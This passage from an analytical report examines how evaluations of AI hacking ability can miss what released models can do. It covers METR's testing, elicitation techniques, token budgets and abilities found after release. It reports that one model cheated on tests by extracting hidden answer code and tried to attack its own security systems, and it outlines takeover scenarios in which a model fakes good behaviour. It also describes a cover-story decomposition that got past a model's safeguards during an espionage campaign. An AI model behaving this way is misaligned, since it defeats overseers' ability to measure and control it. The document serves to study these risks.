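More time would not solve every problem, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend and partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied.

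METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, though METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

Evaluators can test models before launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not a release was near. METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. A similar exercise for hacking or biology could find a dangerous ability well before release, although a model that finished training the week after the exercise would not be tested until the next one.

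### What early access is worth

Shlegeris estimated that insiders at frontier AI companies are 2.5 months ahead of outsiders, meaning that a job at one would be as useful to him as knowing now everything he was going to know 2.5 months later. His estimate was close to the median view of the company staff he had asked.

Most of that value comes from what employees know about safety work, such as how their company trains a model's character and combines safety training with training for ability. Shlegeris thinks insiders have only a small lead in knowing what models can do, because competition makes companies release a model soon after testing it. He rates knowledge of algorithms lowest. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, which suggests to him that the companies have few important technical secrets. Employees also learn mainly about their own company and, like outsiders, have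 to wait for news of the others.

The figure therefore measures something different from the gaps in the first table. Shlegeris knows many people at AI companies and hears the industry's rumours. The head of security at a water utility probably doesn't, and would gain more from inside access. Shlegeris's reasoning implies that a well-connected outsider is less than 2.5 months behind on the narrower question of whether a new model can break into networks.

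He expects the insiders' lead to shrink while companies compete closely. It could later grow if one company pulled far ahead, perhaps because its AI was speeding up its research, and so felt less pressure to release its models. By then, two months would also bring more progress. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer thought that companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained on the large models' answers. Tests of the product would then understate what the company's own staff could do.

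In 2026, developers and the US government held models back because they considered them dangerous, even though the leading companies were still closely matched. Shlegeris had a different cause of delay in mind.

### The dispute over holding models back

Delaying a model's release gives outsiders more time to prepare only if the developer tells them early what it found, because the public has no warning until somebody publishes the finding. Otherwise, outsiders benefit only because attackers also have to wait for that model.

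On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking in GPT-6 Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and the limited release followed 27 days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the release went to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with paying customers due to follow "in the coming days". Most defenders had almost four weeks' notice, but they couldn't yet use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

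Some people who worry about AI risk nevertheless oppose such delays. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that holding back a release can make things worse unless the company also slows development and internal use. Its main concern is an AI that takes power for itself or for a few people. A company first uses a new model internally to do AI research, and that model helps build a more capable successor. If the internal model has the wrong goals, the successor may have them too. By the time anyone decides whether to release the successor, it may be able to fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it, in which case checks that apply only at release would come too late.

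On this view, delaying release also does harm. If the public sees only older models, people know less about what AI can do and have less time to adapt, while only a few companies and officials have the best systems. The jump is also larger when a much stronger model comes out. The post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, since its author thinks the risk of a global catastrophe from models at that level is low.

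*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) proposed using the time before release as an adaptation buffer, in which security firms could use an unreleased model to find and fix flaws before attackers had one as capable. Without this buffer, a general release gives the model to attackers and defenders on the same day, and defenders then have to find flaws, write patches and install them faster than attackers can exploit the flaws.

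AI Futures Notes accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers the effect over roughly one to five years unclear and expects delay to be harmful in the long run. It also objects that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one, mainly public awareness, research on AI safety and tools for better collective decisions. But fixing a flaw in an operating system requires only that the people who maintain it have access to the model. Delaney and Acharya therefore have the stronger case for warnings about hacking, provided that a company gives defenders the model and enough time to use it. Their proposal does much less about the danger that most concerns AI Futures Notes, which starts with a company's internal use of the model.

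Internal use has already caused harm, in the attack on Hugging Face described earlier. After that incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the hacking evaluation that led to the attack, to see whether a model would attack the security systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI later saw that Astra might be Critical, it also paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Under the new rules in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models go through a period of restricted internal use before staff can use them widely as coding agents. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of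 Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting its staff use the model widely, a step it had never taken before.

A model can also be stolen or leaked before its release. Delaney and Acharya point out that a rival state would have to steal an internal model to reach the frontier, because one already on sale would be months old. Security has not always been good. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Google described its protection for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of five security levels defined by the RAND research institute, and only the fifth is meant to stop the most capable attackers. Postponing the release does nothing to prevent theft, and it gives a thief more time with the model before the public has it.

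### Who hears about an unreleased model

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. They must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act will add similar requirements for public releases at the start of 2027.

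Three months is long compared with recent gaps. Suppose a model spends 42 days in internal use before release, as Mythos Preview did before its limited release, and a report is due every 91 days. If the timing is random, there is only about a 46% chance that a report falls due during those 42 days. Otherwise, the state gets its next report after the model is out. With a gap of seven months, like GPT-4's after pretraining, at least two reports would always fall due before release. A rule that required a report whenever staff began to use a significantly more capable model would avoid this problem.

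Voluntary reports have the same weakness. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's system card in April 2026, six weeks after internal use began. At that point, the company's latest general risk report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

How the rules define deployment also matters. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is blurred, so a company might avoid its duties for a system that its staff use every day. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes defining internal deployment by the work a model does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. It uses the term "unreleased models" for those that outsiders can't use, and notes that their abilities are especially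 hard to assess. Outsiders most need a warning about unreleased models, but a definition based only on internal work could miss one that a company is simply storing until launch.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that some models may never be released. If a developer cancels a release and says it did so because the model behaved badly in tests, the public learns something about how the model behaves, but a network defender would also want to know whether it is better at hacking than the models already on sale. A duty to publish a risk report before release doesn't require the developer to disclose this, because the duty never takes effect if the release is cancelled.

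If a model found a weakness in a widely used form of encryption, for example, its developer might also warn the government and keep the details from nearly everyone else. Secrecy would make it harder for attackers to reproduce the finding, but engineers couldn't start replacing the encryption until someone with access to the details explained what was wrong with it.

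## How much more a released model can be made to do

Outside testers often get about a week with a new model, while users have months or years after its release. The difference between what the two groups get the model to do is called the elicitation gap, and the argument that evaluations give warning in time depends on this gap being small.

Most published figures measure how much a model can improve after its main training, and some of these improvements are very large. But testers can use the same techniques as attackers, so a large improvement doesn't by itself mean that attackers can get much more out of a model than testers did.

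### Six ways to get more out of a finished model

The easiest way to get more out of a released model is to change the prompt, for example by adding a few solved examples or asking the model to reason step by step. A user can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running commands. Scaffolding software can split a long task into parts, keep notes and pass the parts to several copies of the model.

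Users can also have the model attempt a task many times and keep the best result. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of chosen data. This costs far less than the original training. They can let it work for longer by raising its token budget, the limit on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it may read and write in one attempt.

Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can recognise success and keep trying after a failure. Hacking often meets both conditions, and success is easy to recognise because a break-in either works or doesn't. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from live systems, which may lock an account after several failed logins. On a live system, the attacker has to improve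 the model beforehand and may then get only one try.

Wei and colleagues showed that some improvements take little computing power. With the equivalent of eight hours on one advanced AI chip, and no help from outside experts or stronger models, they raised an open-weight model's score on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting point. At that rate, a score of 50% would rise to more than 70%. The challenges came from a competition for high school students and the model was not a leading one, so the result is weak evidence about serious attacks. They also looked at seven earlier evaluations, including the developers' own reports on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that none had let the model rewrite its own prompts, train on its own successes or redesign its own workflow.

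### Drawing out an ability or adding one

Some of these techniques elicit an ability the model already has, and others teach it a new one. In principle, elicitation makes the model more likely to do something it could already have done within a reasonable number of attempts, while teaching a new ability gets it to do something it would practically never have done.

However, what counts as a reasonable number of attempts depends on the attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, would solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a company's network can't make that many attempts, but someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own machine can, so for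 that person the model already has the ability.

Making a rare success common can also give a model a new ability. If an attack has ten steps and the model gets each one right 5% of the time, it will almost never complete the attack. If further training raises the success rate to 90% per step, it will complete the attack about a third of the time, even though it could already do each step occasionally. Tools also make it harder to separate existing abilities from new ones, since a web browser gives the model facts it never learned.

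The distinction matters for the warning interval mainly because of the effort involved. A better prompt may be enough to draw out an existing ability, while teaching a new one usually requires suitable data. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with ten more points on a hacking test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore expressed improvements in terms of training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has three steps:

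1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute $C$.
2. Apply the technique and measure the model's new score.
3. Estimate $C'$, the compute needed to train a model that reaches this score without the technique.

The gain is $C'/C$.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases in which a small model with an added technique beat a larger model without it. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters attempted each mathematics problem 100 times, and a second model, trained to check answers, picked the best one. Together they beat a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The larger version took an estimated 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique improved the small model's results by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

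The table gives some of their other estimates. It lists the extra training cost as a share of the original training cost, and the running cost as a multiple of the cost of running the model without the technique.

| Technique | Gain | Extra training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
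| Calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on some benchmarks | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Scaffold that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |

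Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a short summary of the same study, puts the gain from some techniques at 5 to 20 times for less than 1% of the training cost. Many organisations that can't afford to train a frontier model can afford 1% of the cost, and writing a prompt costs almost nothing.

These estimates are rough, and there are reasons to think they are too high. Researchers who publish a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. When extra compute barely helps on a benchmark, even a modest improvement from a technique produces a very large estimate. Simple extrapolation gave one combination of fine-tuning and voting among answers a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some extrapolated figures seem implausibly high. Their estimate for step-by-step reasoning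 also fell considerably when they recalculated it with data from other models.

The gains from different techniques can't simply be multiplied, because two techniques that each give a tenfold gain may correct many of the same mistakes. Using both would then give far less than a hundredfold gain. Eli and Joel, working with the risk assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how much such techniques add over time. They concluded that they had too little data and that running experiments on tests of dangerous abilities would be better. None of the techniques in the table had been measured on hacking or weapons.

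### From compute to months

If developers increase training compute by a factor of $g$ every year, a gain of $G$ is worth

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}.$$

The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth | Gain of 5 | Gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 18 months | 33 months |
| 4 times | 14 months | 26 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 16 months |

If compute grows fourfold a year, a technique with a gain of 5 to 20 lets people do with an existing model what would otherwise require a model from about one to two years later. Effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows faster. If it grows tenfold a year, the rate assumed earlier for illustration, the same gains put people only 8 to 16 months ahead.

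Even the smaller figures are large compared with the safety margins described earlier. A technique with a gain of 20 would use up Anthropic's original sixfold margin, unless the testers had already applied that technique.

The conversion has other weaknesses. More training compute improves a model at almost everything, but a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The formula also leaves out running costs, and an attacker may not be able to pay 200 times as much for every answer. Developers have since built many of the techniques from 2023 into their products. Current models reason step by step and use tools by default, so nobody can get those gains again by adding them.

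For hacking, a more current conversion uses the time horizon instead of compute. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. A technique that doubles a model's time horizon is therefore equivalent to four or five months of progress. This rate describes what models can do now and includes progress from every source, but the conversion still assumes that progress is steady.

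### How much a well-trained model has left to give

In 2024, METR measured how much GPT-4's performance improved after pretraining. It gave several versions of the model 195 moderately easy tasks, such as fixing a faulty server or building a simple website. With a basic scaffold, the version straight from pretraining completed about 5% of them, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed about 30%. That improvement was similar to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffold.

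METR then tried to raise the success rate by changing the prompts, adding tools, and having the model propose eight actions at each step, from which a specially trained model chose the best. The rate rose to about 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than METR's basic one, so a careless attacker can easily get less out of a model than the testers did.

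If testers examine a model before its developer has trained it to follow instructions and use tools, they can miss most of what it will soon be able to do. Once the developer has done this training well, outsiders may find much less to add. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only in a limited way, through OpenAI's own service, and expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

OpenAI had no such restriction with gpt-oss. Before the company released the weights, Wallace and other OpenAI researchers played the part of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

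In biology, the model's scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about making biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version did better than the expert baseline. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite extra training for that task. Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and letting the model use the web. Testing only the release version would therefore have badly understated what an attacker could get from the model.

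In hacking, the same effort achieved very little. The model had never refused these tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. None of the other methods Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. In simulated networks, the model completed no attack without hints. It usually failed because it managed its time poorly, made mistakes with tools or gave up too early, and further training on hacking challenges did not fix these problems.

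OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In most comparisons, the modified model also scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold.

This is the most thorough attempt among these studies to close the elicitation gap before a release, though OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer. Wallace and colleagues list ways a real attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

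Wei and colleagues achieved a much larger relative gain with eight hours of computing, but they began with an older model and easier tasks. OpenAI, by contrast, had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent. The more of this training a developer does before the tests, the less capability attackers can add by the same means.

### Larger token budgets

Since late 2025, the clearest evidence of a gap has come from letting models work for longer. In METR's 2024 experiment, the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security firm Irregular, found that on hacking tasks, models released since November 2025 benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. AISI gave them up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and they solved about 8% of its tasks only after the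 first 10 million.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. At a constant gain per doubling, this model would succeed about 17% of the time with 10 million tokens and pass 20% at about 14 million. Testers who set a warning threshold of 20% and stopped at 10 million tokens would report that the model was below it, even though the model would be well above it for an attacker who used 50 million.

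Many attackers could afford that, since an attempt with the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing costs more in total because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each, while an attacker may need only one success. But 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000 at AISI's average, which is not much for a government or a large developer. Time may be a bigger constraint than money when outside testers have only a few days.

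To help testers choose a budget, Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because the model rarely finishes the task. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Testers who stop before the lowest point are using a smaller budget than a sensible attacker would choose.

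The best-known figure for the effect of a larger budget comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation. As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports, Lyptus used 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. Among models released since 2024, this time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* adds that GPT-5.3 Codex had a budget of 2 million tokens for this result, and that its horizon rose to 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the measured doubling time, the difference is worth

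$$5.7 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{10.5}{3.1}\right) \approx 10 \text{ months}.$$

By this calculation, anyone who paid for five times as many tokens in March could do what other users could not do until the following January.

The design of the comparison makes the ten months less certain. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus gave the larger budget only to tasks the model had failed. Those tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens, while every earlier success still counted. The model would probably have passed some of them on a second attempt even with the old budget, just by luck.

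A rough calculation suggests that a second attempt alone could account for most of the gain. Suppose that GPT-5.3 Codex succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 37 minutes, and that its success rate falls smoothly to 50% at 3.1 hours. (The 37 minutes is an assumption, not a result from the study.) If a second attempt had the same chance of success as the first, even after a failure, it would raise the horizon to about 8.6 hours with no extra tokens. The larger budget would then account only for the rise from 8.6 to 10.5 hours, which is less than two months of progress. This is an extreme case, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail the same task again. The effect of the budget alone is therefore probably between two and ten months of progress.

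The longest task Lyptus tested was 6.8 hours long, according to the same summary, so the 10.5-hour horizon is an extrapolation.

For an attacker who can try again, it doesn't matter whether the second attempt or the extra tokens brought success. Ten months is a reasonable but uncertain estimate of the difference between a tester who tries once with 2 million tokens and an attacker who repeats the failures with 10 million. The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tokens, and it doesn't apply to attacks on live systems that allow no second attempt.

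AISI also sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures its own time horizons, so that it can compare old models with new ones. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Its trend is therefore useful for judging how fast models improve, but it understates what they can do. In its simulated networks, AISI has used up to 100 million tokens and thinks results would probably keep improving with more.

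So far this evidence covers only hacking. AISI notes that METR's results suggest larger budgets may help less with some other software tasks. Wallace and colleagues found no benefit in biology from having gpt-oss answer a question many times and taking the most common answer, though this uses extra tokens differently from letting a model keep working.

### Whether developers have closed the gap

Someone who trusts the tests could reply that developers have learned to get the most out of their own models, and that newer models need less scaffolding. The experiments on GPT-4 and gpt-oss support this for scaffolds and extra training in hacking. In both, skilled people worked hard to improve a model that its developer had already trained well, and they gained little.

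Token budgets are different because newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones did. A tester who keeps last year's limit will therefore miss more of what each new model can do, even with an excellent scaffold. Testers can fix this with more money and time, which is easier than finding a new technique, but attackers don't need a new technique to raise the budget either.

Newer models need less scaffolding, which also helps people who could never have built a scaffold. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests on the same hacking challenges. In the first, people had up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. In the second, in April 2026, Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved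 each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

Both the model and the software around it changed between the two tests, so the comparison can't show how much the software contributed. The targets also had no defenders. But a tester who judged the danger only by how well people did with a chatbot would have badly underestimated what a novice could do eight months later. Testers should at least try every tool that an amateur can install.

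Professional testers don't claim to have found the most a model can do. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model was good at separate parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete multi-stage operation. It added that other scaffolds and elicitation methods might be needed to find the most the model could do.

### Comparing testers' effort with attackers'

The size of a gain doesn't determine how much warning is lost. If testers and attackers both use a technique, the test already includes its effect. Let $G_a$ be the total gain that attackers get from all their techniques, and $G_t$ the gain that the testers got. The warning is then shorter by

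$$m = 12 \times \frac{\ln(G_a / G_t)}{\ln g}$$

months, where $g$ is again the yearly growth in compute. This is the delay $m$ in the earlier formula for the warning interval. At fourfold growth, it comes to:

| Attackers' gain | Testers' gain | Warning lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none (factor of 1) | 26 months |
| 20 | 5 | 12 months |
| 20 | 20 | none |
| 5 | 20 | 12 months gained |

In the last row, testers get more out of the model than attackers can, so the warning comes before attackers could get the same results from a model of that strength. This can happen in practice because a developer can test a version without refusals and train it with methods that few outsiders have. The modified gpt-oss probably went well beyond what an amateur could have produced, though a state with its own AI specialists might match it.

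This is why testers have to decide which attacker they are trying to match. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind aims for about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. It says that going further would probably be too conservative, but that there is no obvious point at which to stop, since further improvement is always possible. Doing more than attackers can do would produce some false alarms. But if testers underestimate attackers and stop too early, they will have less warning time than they expect, and they won't know how much less.

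Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to check this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 75% for its promise to match its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it worries about. The developer lost marks because it didn't say what those resources were or how much compute it would use for fine-tuning. AISI wants testers to report their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time, which some organisations already do. With those numbers, a hospital's security team could at least see whether a model had failed a task or merely run out of tokens.

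Even testers who use every known technique can't test the effect of one that hasn't been invented. Suppose a model passes its tests in January, and it would take four times as much compute to make it dangerous. In July, someone publishes a technique that improves the model as much as five times the compute would. The model is now dangerous, although its developer has released nothing new. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend treating test results as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer. Testers can also retest older models whenever a powerful new technique appears, but the developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model only if it is closed.

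## Abilities found after release

People keep finding new abilities in a model for months after its release. These findings are the most direct evidence of what the earlier tests missed, but they are a biased sample because people seldom publish attempts that found nothing.

### What counts as a later discovery

An ability counts as found after release if someone demonstrated it when the model was already available and the developer had not reported it. Many news stories about surprising AI abilities don't qualify. Some describe a new use of a known ability, and others publicize an ability the developer had already reported.

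The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on 14 August 2026. In its model description, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reported that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. The model's scores on writing exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) were more than double those of GLM-5.2.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 29 September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. It was published by Anthropic, which sells competing models, and included a new measurement showing that simple techniques got round the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Z.ai had already reported the exploit-building ability 46 days earlier, so counting the September post as its discovery would record a delay that never happened. A month later, Epoch AI used the same ability in a new way,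 to attack Firefox.

A harmful use discovered after release does not always mean that the tests missed an ability. If the developer had already reported the ability, the tests worked, but people failed to foresee how it could be used.

### Ten cases

In the table, "new" means the case meets the definition above. "Unclear" means the developer had already reported good results on related hacking tests, so it is debatable whether the ability was new. The intervals run from release to publication, except in the espionage case, where it ends when Anthropic detected the attackers.

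| Model | Released | Later shown | Date | Added | Interval | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Solving arithmetic problems step by step | January 2022 | Examples with written-out reasoning | 20 months | New |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Exploiting published flaws | 11 April 2024 | Scaffold, descriptions of the flaws | 13 months | New |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | Finding memory errors in test programs | 20 June 2024 | Debugger and other tools, repeated attempts | 7.5 months | New |
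| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Finding an unknown flaw in Linux | 22 May 2025 | Expert, 100 attempts | 36 days | New use |
| Claude Code | 22 May 2025 | Doing most of the work in an espionage campaign | Mid-September 2025 | Scaffold, cover story, human operators | about 4 months | New use |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Exploiting an unknown flaw in QuickJS | January 2026 | Expert, scaffold, large token budget | about 5 weeks | Unclear |
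| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Writing a Firefox exploit | 6 March 2026 | Hundreds of attempts, weakened browser | 29 days | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (limited) | Breaking the mathematics of HAWK | 28 July 2026 | Scaffold, 60 hours, $100,000 | 16 weeks | New |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Hacking about as well as Opus 4.6 | 8 July 2026 | Standard tests | 22 days | New |
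| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Attacking six Firefox releases | 29 October 2026 | Simple tools, up to 48 hours per release | 11 weeks | New use |

How long it took to discover that GPT-3 did better when it worked step by step depends heavily on which discovery and which version of the model are counted. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in January 2022 by Google researchers led by Jason Wei, showed that large models, including GPT-3, solved many more word problems if the examples in the prompt spelled out the reasoning. In May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" alone raised one GPT-3 model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. That version of GPT-3 was only ten weeks old. But in the summer of 2020, a month or two after the original GPT-3's release, players of AI Dungeon, a text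 game that ran on it, had already noticed that the model did better at arithmetic when a character explained each step.

OpenAI's safety report at GPT-4's launch in March 2023 described the model as poor at building exploits. Thirteen months later, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave GPT-4 tools and a simple scaffold, and it exploited 13 of 15 published flaws. Without the published descriptions it exploited only one, which shows that it could rarely find flaws by itself. Real attackers can read the descriptions too, so the ability was still dangerous to systems whose owners had not yet installed the fix. The 13-month delay is an upper limit, because Fang's group probably used a newer version of GPT-4 than the one released at launch.

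GPT-4 Turbo's ability to find memory errors in code was underestimated mainly because of how it was first tested. In April 2024, researchers at Meta reported that the model scored 5% on finding one type of memory error in small programs. Two months later, Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, published *Project Naptime*. They gave the same model a debugger, a code browser and a way to run Python, and let it try several times. Its score rose to 100%, and on a harder type of error it rose from 24% to 76%. The model did not have these tools in the April test, though human experts use a debugger for this kind of work.

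Two other discoveries depended on many attempts. The security researcher Sean Heelan had o3 read part of the Linux code that shares files over a network. He first tested its reliability on a flaw he already knew about, and o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, a tester who tries once will miss the flaw 92% of the time, and would need about 28 tries for a 90% chance of finding it. When Heelan gave the model more code, it reported a second flaw that he had not known about.

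Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an exploit for a Firefox flaw. Anthropic ran several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, and only two succeeded, both in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. A tester who made ten attempts would most likely have seen no successful exploit.

Heelan's expertise also contributed to the o3 result. He chose which code to examine, and he could tell the real flaws from the many false alarms in o3's reports. An amateur with the same model and budget might have got a hundred reports and been unable to sort them. In a later experiment, Heelan asked agents built on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 to write exploits for an unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits*, GPT-5.2 completed every task and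 Opus 4.5 failed only two. Expert judgement adds less to this kind of task because a working exploit is easy to recognise.

GLM-5.2 is the simplest case, since its developer had published no results on hacking benchmarks. On 8 July the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, found that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI used its standard tests, so the delay came from missing information and had little to do with elicitation. On 25 June, nine days after the model's release and 13 days before CAISI's result, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security firms were impressed by the model and that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak.

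Some early claims about GLM-5.2 were overstated. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* based its headline largely on one class of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user may see the record they ask for. The security firm Semgrep scored GLM-5.2 at about 39% on finding such flaws, using a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Matching another model on that task is weak evidence about whether GLM-5.2 can take over a network.

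### The espionage campaign of 2025

In one of the ten cases, attackers showed what the model could do. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded against a few of them.

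The attackers chose the targets and built a scaffold that divided each attack into small jobs, most of which looked harmless on their own. They told Claude it was working for a security company on defensive tests. Claude then searched for weak points, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that human operators stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

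Anthropic already knew that Claude Code could help with break-ins, having reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The later attack differed in its degree of automation and the kind of attacker. The attackers mostly used ordinary, freely available hacking tools, so a test of whether Claude could invent advanced techniques would have missed the danger. Testing whether it could run many simple steps in sequence would have been closer to what happened.

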